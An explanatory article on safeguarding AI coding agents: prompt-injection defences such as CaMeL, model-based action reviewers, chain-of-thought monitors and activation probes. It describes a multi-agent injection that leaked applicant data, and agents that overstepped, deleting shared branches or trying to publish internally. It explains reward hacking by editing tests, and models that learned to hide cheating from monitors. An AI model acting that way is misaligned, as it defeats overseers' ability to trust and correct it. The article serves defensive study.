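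### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

A gate that checks a finished tool call acts after planted text may already have influenced the model. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" for such attacks, says they are possible because the user's instructions and the text of emails or web pages enter the model as a single stream of tokens. He knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream while safely applying them to the text in another.

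CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record its source and who may read it.

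Suppose the developer asks for a summary of a customer's bug report in the team's chat channel. The plan might be:

```
report  = read_issue(412)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this report", report)
post_message("payments-team", summary)
```

If the report contains an instruction to send the live key somewhere, the planning model never reads it. The quarantined model does read it and might produce a misleading summary, but the program has no step that opens the credentials file, and text in the report can't add one.

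The tags deal with attacks on the data itself. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such designs, the quarantined model extracts an email address from an untrusted message. The address keeps its "untrusted" label wherever the program uses it. Before the program sends an email, the policy checks that neither the subject nor the body is labeled untrusted. The shop could use a similar rule to refuse any payment whose amount came from a customer's message.

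A fixed plan can still contain choices that an attacker can influence, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. If the plan is to refund the customer when a report describes an overcharge, whoever wrote the report effectively decides whether the refund is issued. The paper also notes that these designs struggle when the necessary sequence of actions is itself in the untrusted data. This is often true of debugging, where the agent can't know which file to open second until it has read the first. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on related design patterns, which acknowledges that the patterns work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

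Researchers disagree somewhat about CaMeL's practical drawbacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the loss of task success on AgentDojo comparatively modest, while Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL affects task success and requires changes to the agent's internal architecture. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make plans hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

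CaMeL's protection also stops at the boundary between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL: an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the database text in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, wrote a new plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

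Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels therefore fixed a real vulnerability, but few of the benchmark's attacks exploited it. Multi-CaMeL also lowered task success, but only modestly with the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data-flow policies, so the figures cover only attempts to change what the agents do, not attempts to corrupt the data they pass along.

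### Model reviewers

Fixed rules and data tags can't determine whether "clean up old branches" permits an agent to delete branches on the company's shared server, because the answer depends on what the user meant. An agent in Anthropic's incident log assumed the instruction did permit this. Until recently, only a person could judge what the user meant, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer coding agents in which a second model makes that judgment.

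*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

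The two reviewers receive quite different information, according to Anthropic's account and to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reviewed | Most calls except reads, edits inside the project and calls that a narrow user rule allows | Requests to leave the sandbox, such as blocked network access or edits outside permitted folders |
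| What the reviewer sees | User messages and bare tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs |
| What it doesn't see | Anything else the agent writes, and tool outputs | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of a sample of real requests that users had approved |
| Bad actions missed | 17% of 52 real overeager actions, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

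The miss rates don't show which reviewer is better, because each company used its own test cases and real overeager actions may be harder to recognise than invented ones. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate also covers only some kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, it rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

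Anthropic's classifier judges the agent's intentions without seeing its reasoning, including justifications such as a claim that the user implicitly approved something earlier. Anthropic also withholds tool outputs, because planted instructions usually arrive there. In tests, adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, possibly because a shorter transcript is easier to read. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

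He and Yu's gate, by contrast, requires a justification. This is less contradictory than it appears, because the gate checks the justification against measurements the agent doesn't control, while a model reviewer might accept it because it sounds convincing.

Because Anthropic withholds some text from its classifier, the classifier can't tell whether a coding agent that cancels "job abc123" found that job ID in a query result or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. With these and other changes, the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement probably doesn't come only from tuning to the test.

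In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger. For instance, it recognised that a command would overwrite shared history, but treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to run it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier blocks attacks. None of the 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, but even without it, attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to block. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so the sandbox and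 reviewer together stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

### Harm that gets past a gate

A gate that checks one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. The coding agent might read the credentials file, which changes nothing, and then run a test script that contacts the payment provider, which is normal for payment code. Together, the two steps can charge a real card. Chetan Arora, a Monash University researcher interviewed by The Indian Express, thinks current monitors are particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. He argues that when an OpenAI agent was refused access to an Australian government site and tried another route, the system should have treated the second attempt as a warning sign.

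The remedy is to let the gate use information from earlier in the run. Anthropic's classifier receives the session's earlier tool calls. A data-tracking gate could mark the run once the agent has read the key and refuse web requests from then on. He and Yu also describe Pro2Guard, a 2025 system from the AgentSpec researchers. It models the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. From this it calculates how likely the run is to reach an unsafe state, so it can intervene before the agent breaks a rule. However, a ban on web requests after reading the key would also stop legitimate ones, a longer history takes more time and money to review, and the probabilities could become inaccurate when developers change the agent. Reviewers of whole trajectories can also look for unsafe sequences of calls, but often only after the payment has gone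 out.

An agent can also use a permitted tool for a purpose that nobody intended. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a rule that allowed uploads would have let it through. The natural remedy is to check the tool call's arguments, especially the destination, as well as the tool. In Progent's evaluation, an agent protected by a simpler defence that removed whole tools completed fewer tasks, and more attacks succeeded, because the defence could only allow a tool for every purpose or for none.

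Someone then has to decide which destinations are acceptable. By default, auto mode trusts only the repository that the user is working in, so a company has to list its own servers and storage or accept more blocked calls. Checking the destination isn't always enough, because two calls with identical arguments can be acceptable in one task and not in another. For example, a support agent may refund a real customer after a complaint, but a coding agent shouldn't issue the same refund to test the code. A gate needs information about the task to distinguish these calls.

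A single call can also start a long program. The command `python fix.py` gives only the names of a program and a file, which don't show what will happen when it runs. Many users have still approved all such commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had rules that allow any script in languages such as Python, and another 5% allowed every shell command. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff did much the same with Codex, and OpenAI's documentation warns that such broad rules often remove the boundary that the reviewer is meant to enforce.

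Auto mode suspends these broad rules. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, its contents appear in the tool calls, and the classifier is instructed to judge the script itself instead of the command that starts it. This works less well for a script that was already in the project, because the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files the agent reads. A sandbox limits the damage from programs that nobody can review in advance, but Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. OpenAI's reviewer also can't see what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that an agent with hidden intentions could act there unseen.

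Finally, people approve by habit. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from the study with paid testers, who refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing.

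People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that users are reading the plans. This is a reason to ask people about a few important matters, such as the plan, and leave routine commands to rules and model reviewers. However, nobody looks at most of what the model reviewer approves, so its mistakes take effect without anyone noticing at the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. At the shop, the developer could let the reviewer handle every shell command and be asked only when the agent tries to change a test or touch the live payment account, which would mean no prompts on most days.

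## Reading the chain of thought

When the coding agent lowers the expected total from 40.00 to 39.99, the tool call reveals little about why. The shop's rounding rule might have changed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers would have to judge the edit without the agent's private reasoning. But suppose that just before the call, the model wrote that it couldn't find the rounding bug and that changing the expected total would at least make the test pass. A CoT monitor that reads this text would have good reason to flag the edit, even though it looks harmless by itself. The scaffold can show the monitor both the reasoning and the tool call before running the edit.

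### Building a monitor

Most CoT monitors are language models. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one made by retraining a small open model. The monitor receives the task, the reasoning text and a description of the behaviour to look for, but not the agent's final answer or any tool output.

For the payment test, the description might be "The agent changes what the test expects instead of repairing the payment code." The designer also has to define when the behaviour counts as present. Yan and colleagues count a behaviour only if it shapes the model's reasoning or actions, so mentioning it isn't enough. Without that rule, the monitor might flag an agent that considered editing the test, rejected the idea and went back to the code.

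The monitor estimates the probability p that the description applies and flags the text when p reaches a threshold t. With t at 0.6, it might flag the passage about making the test pass, with a score of 0.9, but not a remark that the total is off by a cent, with a score of 0.2. Lowering t catches more bad edits but also raises more false alarms. Yan and colleagues use a separate set of examples to choose a single threshold, which they apply to every kind of behaviour.

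A long run can contain more reasoning than the monitor can process at once, so Yan and colleagues split it into overlapping windows and repeat the description and the task with each one. During training, they average only the two highest window scores. If they averaged all of them, the low scores from pages of ordinary debugging could offset the high score from one incriminating paragraph.

Monitors are compared by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of good cases that the monitor leaves alone. On a scale of 0 to 100, a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and random flagging scores at most 25. Across 11 kinds of behaviour, OwlSight averaged 69.6 when the description was specific and 66.8 when it was broad. Qwen3.8-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, averaged 68.3 and 55.1 respectively.

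The averages don't show how weak the monitors are at detecting reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was for. Editing the payment test to make it pass is an example. On reward hacking, OwlSight scored 18.0 with specific descriptions and 40.9 with broad ones. A score of 18.0 means that the monitor either caught fewer than 43% of the bad cases or cleared fewer than 43% of the good ones. The best score with specific descriptions, 43.9, came from a monitor that scored zero with broad ones. A shop that wants to catch edited tests should therefore measure a monitor on edited tests, even if its average score is high.

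The designer must also decide how often the monitor runs. It can run at every step before the tool call takes effect, at the end of each turn when the agent reports back, or once over the whole run. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews whole sessions. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to check whether the agent's actions stayed consistent with the user's intent and whether any crossed the company's security or compliance boundaries. It assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction.

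A monitor that runs at every step can stop a payment before it goes out, but it has many more chances to be wrong. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports that a real-time monitor raised two false alarms on 193 error-free pieces of reasoning, a false positive rate of 1.04%. If the same rate applied independently to each of 100 steps, about 65% of error-free runs would have at least one false alarm. A per-step monitor therefore needs either a very low false positive rate or a mild response to a flag, such as a second check by a stronger model.

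The shop may not be able to build any of this itself. A monitor on the developer's machine can read only Codex's summary of the reasoning, so it could miss the sentence that matters.

### Useful text that isn't a faithful account

A CoT is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that led to the answer. Monitorability is a looser requirement, since the monitor only has to predict the property it was asked about. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. The text isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can easily follow it. A monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing from the text or is there in a form the monitor can't understand.

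*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) builds a safety argument on this looser requirement. Developers would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would catch the dangerous reasoning if the model did write it out. The rest of the text could be irrelevant or inaccurate. But it is hard to measure what a model can do without written reasoning. A test overestimates this ability if it lets the model work things out in its answer, and may underestimate it if it removes all intermediate text, because some models do better when they have filler text to compute over, even if that text is meaningless.

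The argument depends on a distinction made in a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. On some tasks, a model needs to reason in text because it can't hold all the steps internally. On others, it tends to reason in text but could give the same answer without it, so the text may be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. A Google DeepMind study from the same year argued that the known failures of CoT monitoring came from this second kind of task, and that the reasoning becomes monitorable when the task requires the model to reason in text.

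Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model's CoT can omit influences on its answer even when the model needs the CoT to reach that answer. One of their tasks was a difficult medical diagnosis with many possible answers. They counted the CoT as necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer directly. This ruled out cases where the CoT only justified an answer the model already had. They then added or removed single facts about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the CoT almost never mentioned either influence.

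Their explanation is that a task can require written reasoning while a particular influence on the answer doesn't. The model may need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, for example, and then take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. They distinguish four levels of necessity:

- **Level 0:** the model may be able to answer without any text.
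- **Level 1:** the model needs the text to reach the answer, but the influence may enter separately.
- **Level 2:** the influence can't be separated from the written reasoning, though it may only bias that reasoning slightly.
- **Level 3.m:** the influence needs at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it.

The paper reports monitoring failures at levels 0, 1 and 2, and hypothesizes that monitoring will become reliable at level 3.m when m is large enough. The experiments used harmless tasks and four open models, so they don't show how often an agent would leave out a harmful motive.

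If the hypothesis is right, a CoT monitor should be better at catching long plans than small biases. To misuse the live payment key, the coding agent has to find it, work out which account it opens and build a request, which probably takes a lot of written reasoning. A slight preference for editing tests over fixing code could influence a choice without appearing in the text, so the shop shouldn't treat its absence from the text as evidence that the agent didn't have it.

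### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025, and Guan and colleagues released most of the data and code in April 2026. The tests come in three types, which differ in what the monitor has to predict:

- **Intervention:** did a change to the input, such as a hint, influence what the model did?
- **Process:** did the model take a certain step, such as using a particular theorem?
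- **Outcome-property:** does the output have a certain property, such as passing tests by cheating?

The score for process and outcome-property tests is the same product of two rates that Yan and colleagues use. Intervention tests need a more complex score, because nobody can tell whether a particular response would have been the same without the hint.

Suppose the shop's developers add a note to the project saying that reviewers only check whether tests pass. Without the note, the agent edits the test in 20% of runs, and with it in 50%. The share of edits that the note must account for is at least

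R = (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.60

A good monitor should therefore report the note's influence in at least 60% of the edits made with the note present. If it reports influence in 45%, its recall is scored as 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, whether or not those are the edits the note influenced.

False alarms count in both conditions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the full formula, in which TPR is the recall just calculated and TNR is the share of good cases left unflagged, without the note (0) and with it (1):

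g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

If the monitor correctly raises no flag in 96% of the runs without the note, and in 94% of the runs where the note was present but the agent left the test alone, the score is 0.75 × √(0.96 × 0.94), or about 0.71.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results from 13 such evaluations in 24 test environments, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. OpenAI gave the monitor only the actions and final outputs, only the CoT, or everything the agent wrote. The monitor did substantially better when it could read the CoT, alone or with everything else, than when it could read only actions and outputs. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses the same metric to test whether models disclose that their own values have biased an answer. It also found much lower scores for every model when the monitor read only the response meant for the user.

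Longer reasoning generally raised the scores. GPT-5.4 Thinking came out somewhat below GPT-5 Thinking and slightly above GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Part of the decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 came from two groups of tests that OpenAI no longer fully trusts. In one, GPT-5.4 often wrote that it was using a planted hint, and the monitor flagged it. The grader then classified the hint as not having changed the final answer and counted the flag as a false alarm. In the other, the monitor checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the grader checked for something narrower. OpenAI plans to leave both groups out of future reports until it has fixed them. This is reasonable, but some of the decline may be real, because GPT-5.4's reasoning was much shorter than GPT-5's in these same tests, and shorter reasoning usually makes monitoring harder.

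Random variation can also make monitorability appear to decline. Each intervention test has 30 runs with the hint and 30 without. A hint that has no effect will look effective about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint had a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this method, one apparent fall in monitorability during a training run turned out to be noise. The model had largely stopped showing the behaviour, so there was too little left to detect.

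OpenAI also tests whether models can control their reasoning text, because a model that does this well might be able to hide things from a monitor. The tests ask for harmless changes, such as avoiding certain words. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This result is reassuring about deliberate concealment on request, but it has little bearing on the unmentioned influences that Bürger and colleagues found, because those require no such control.

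### What the answer leaves out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much a monitor misses when it reads only the final answer. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. For the 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, Young searched the thinking text and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

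| Where the hint-related words appeared | Responses | Share of all 10,506 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4% is a share of all hint-following responses. Of the 9,222 responses whose thinking text contained the words, 63.1% omitted them from the answer. A monitor that read only the answers would find no acknowledgment in 7,056 responses (67.2%), which include both the thinking-only cases and those where the words appeared nowhere.

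These figures are rough. Young's search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the hint, and the search also missed paraphrases. Some models would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. Young's count doesn't correct for this, as OpenAI's intervention tests do with baseline runs.

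The difference between models is harder to explain away. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained the words, although 93.0% of its thinking texts did. For Qwen3.5-27B, only 19.6% of responses contained the words only in the thinking text. The type of hint also mattered. Responses that followed the professor's hint mentioned it in both the thinking text and the answer 58.8% of the time, while those that followed an improperly obtained answer mostly mentioned it only in the thinking text. A developer who relies on the coding agent's closing message could easily learn that the test passes without learning how the agent got it to pass.

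### Legibility and coverage

The intervention tests require many runs of each task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes a method that takes less compute. A language model reads an existing CoT and scores it from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person who speaks the language of the prompt can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer.

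One of their examples asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. If the model writes only that it must compute √25 = 5, it gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage because it skipped the steps that lead to 25. A complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English.

Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers to hard questions. A correct answer to a hard question implies that the model did the necessary reasoning, so a gap in the text suggests that it did some of that reasoning without writing it down. They tested five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. A second scoring model gave similar results.

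These models are now old. The method also relies on the scoring model to judge which steps are too obvious to need writing down, so a more capable scorer may accept larger gaps in the reasoning. The scores describe how a model reasons by default, and Emmons and colleagues say they don't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor. The scores are probably most useful for comparing versions of the same model. If coverage fell from 98% to 80% after a change in training, the developers would know to investigate before release.

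### How much a monitor can learn from the text

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines what must be true of a CoT for any monitor to benefit from reading it. In the paper's notation, X is the prompt, Z is the CoT, O is the output and Y is the property of interest, such as whether the output edits the test. The conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X) measures how much the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

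They define uplift as

δ = accuracy with the prompt and CoT − accuracy with the prompt alone

Both accuracies are those of the best possible monitor. Suppose the shop gives its agent the same prompt 1,000 times:

| | Reasoning proposes changing the total | Reasoning doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits the test | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Agent repairs the code | 30 | 670 | 700 |

A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by always predicting a repair, which is right 70% of the time. A monitor that also reads the reasoning predicts an edit whenever the text proposes one. It is right in 280 + 670 = 950 runs, or 95%, an uplift of 25 percentage points.

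Uplift is impossible if I(Z;O|X) is zero, because the text then gives no information about what the agent will do. But a positive value isn't enough. Reasoning that only discusses what to call a variable helps predict the output, but it may not help predict whether the agent will edit the test. In that case, accuracy stays at 70% and the uplift is zero. Uplift requires information about the property itself, and Anwar and colleagues prove that δ can't exceed √(2·I(Y;Z|X)). This limit is loose, at about 92 percentage points for the runs in the table.

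Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare behaviour. The earlier credentials-file monitor, with its 80% recall, was right in 976 of its 1,000 runs, while a monitor that never flags anything would have been right in 990. Their g-mean² scores, 0.78 and zero respectively, reflect their value to the shop much better.

Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may misinterpret the text and predict the wrong output, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it counts as the behaviour being monitored, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to matter more with current models, and their examples include monitors that misclassify behaviour because of misleading justifications. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from its pre-action classifier so that such justifications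 can't influence it. A designer could get some of the benefit of both approaches by pairing a CoT monitor with a reviewer that doesn't see the reasoning, and letting the monitor add objections to a tool call but never cancel the reviewer's.

### When training spoils the text

Lowering an agent's reward in training whenever a good monitor flags its reasoning can teach the agent to cheat without writing down its plan. Suppose the coding agent gets 1 point if the payment test passes and loses 1 point if the monitor flags it. An honest repair that succeeds 30% of the time gets 0.3 points on average. Editing the test after writing down the plan gets 1 − 1 = 0 points. Editing the test without mentioning the plan gets 1 point, the highest reward of the three, so reinforcement learning tends to produce that behaviour.

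Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the problem in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). According to their summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, reasoning models often cheated in complex ways on realistic coding tasks, and a CoT monitor detected this far more accurately than a monitor that read only actions. But when the researchers used the CoT in the reward, the models could quickly learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. OpenAI's policy since then has been to avoid grading CoTs directly in training.

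Anwar and colleagues saw the same thing happen in stages. They trained a small model to write code that had to pass two visible tests, and used a hidden third test to check whether the solution worked. With a monitor in the reward, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating.

In two other tasks, the reasoning became misleading even without a monitor in the reward. In one, a set of hard maths problems, the grader accepted any negative number as correct, and the model wrote plausible working before giving a negative answer. When Anwar and colleagues added a monitor to the reward here, the monitor's accuracy fell further, yet the CoTs scored 3.95 out of 4 for legibility and 3.27 for coverage. A version that didn't learn to cheat scored almost the same (3.95 and 3.33), so high legibility and coverage scores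 shouldn't reassure anyone about a model trained against a monitor.

That better-behaved version was trained with an extra reward for reasoning that helps to predict the output, an estimate of I(Z;O|X). With this reward, cheating disappeared from the coding task and never developed in the maths task. It fell but persisted in a third task, translating mathematical statements into formal code. This suggests that training can also preserve monitorability, although the models had 7 billion parameters and the researchers had deliberately pushed them to explore cheating.

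A developer can also make the CoT less reliable for monitoring without grading it. Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, trained models against a monitor that saw only their outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, because the output depends on the text before it. Training then reinforces both.

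In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own policy by giving the graders that assign rewards access to the CoT in training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the error with a new automated system that searches training runs for such errors. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group that saw a draft of the disclosure, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training trajectories.

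OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little harm, because access to the CoT had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found Instant's score unaffected.

Redwood Research mostly agrees and says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The evidence rules out a large effect but could easily miss a narrow one. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only in those. That would be about 15 in every million of all trajectories (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake). The model might learn never to mention such goals, while its other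 reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

Whether so few examples could change a model depends on how much training it received, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI ran experiments in which CoT grading did not change several features of the reasoning, and nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. But they didn't test whether a model stops mentioning rare and alarming goals. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that this kind of suppression happened. If it did, Redwood expects that the CoT would still usually reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The greater loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals.

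Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of CoTs to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error had affected Opus 4.6.

Redwood Research warns against focusing only on accidents like these, because training on outputs may do more damage than a small amount of CoT grading. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out could pass from one model to the next. The shop can't inspect any of this training. But if its provider lets it read the reasoning, it can keep a set of tasks with a known shortcut, like the editable payment test, and remeasure its monitor's recall on them whenever the provider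 releases a new model.

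## Reading the model's internal activations

A CoT monitor can't flag an influence that the model never writes down. An activation probe may still detect it, because the probe doesn't depend on the text. People can't read activations directly, so developers have to train the probe on examples of the behaviour they want to catch.

### Building a probe

Suppose the shop switches to an open model on its own machines, where it can record activations, and wants a warning when the coding agent is about to rewrite a test to make it pass. To train a probe, the developers collect past runs and label them 1 if the agent changed the expected result and 0 if it repaired the code. The two groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the bad runs all involve payments and the good ones all involve documentation, the probe can score perfectly just by detecting payments. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues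 (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, checked for such shortcuts with a classifier that only counts words, and removed training examples that it could classify from giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The developers then replay the runs and record the activations. Each layer's activations at one token form a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. Developers usually save only a few layers and tokens. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which they chose by testing an early version of their probe. A probe on the last token of the input gives a score before the model writes anything, while a probe on the reasoning tokens gives its score later but uses more information.

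The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector h, converted to a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the bad examples and close to 0 for the good ones. The model itself doesn't change. Here is the calculation for a vector of only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1.5:

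| What the agent is doing | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the rounding | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.6 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.4 | 0.20 |
| About to edit the test | (1.2, −0.4) | 2.4 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 1.3 | 0.79 |

A run has thousands of tokens, so the developers need a way to combine the scores. Suppose ten tokens in a row score 1.3 and the other 990 score −1.4. The average is −1.37, which gives p = 0.20, the same as for ordinary debugging. Taking the highest score gives 0.79, but a single stray token in a harmless run would give 0.79 too. Instead, the developers can average every window of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. This gives 0.79 for the suspicious passage and only 0.24 for a stray token.

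Finally, the developers choose a threshold using runs they kept out of training. When Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, instead used the training runs to set a threshold that should have flagged about 5% of harmless runs, it flagged 29% of new ones.

The threshold should also apply to the whole run, because false alarms accumulate over its steps, as they do for a CoT monitor. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that it takes at least 59 safe runs to be 95% confident that at most 5% of future safe runs will raise any alarm. The shop would take the highest score from each run and set the threshold at the highest of those 59 scores. The chance that none of the 59 scores falls in the top 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. This only works if future runs resemble the 59. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, thresholds designed for a 10% false alarm rate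 produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm at a particular threshold. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out a planted instruction.

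### Cost and timing

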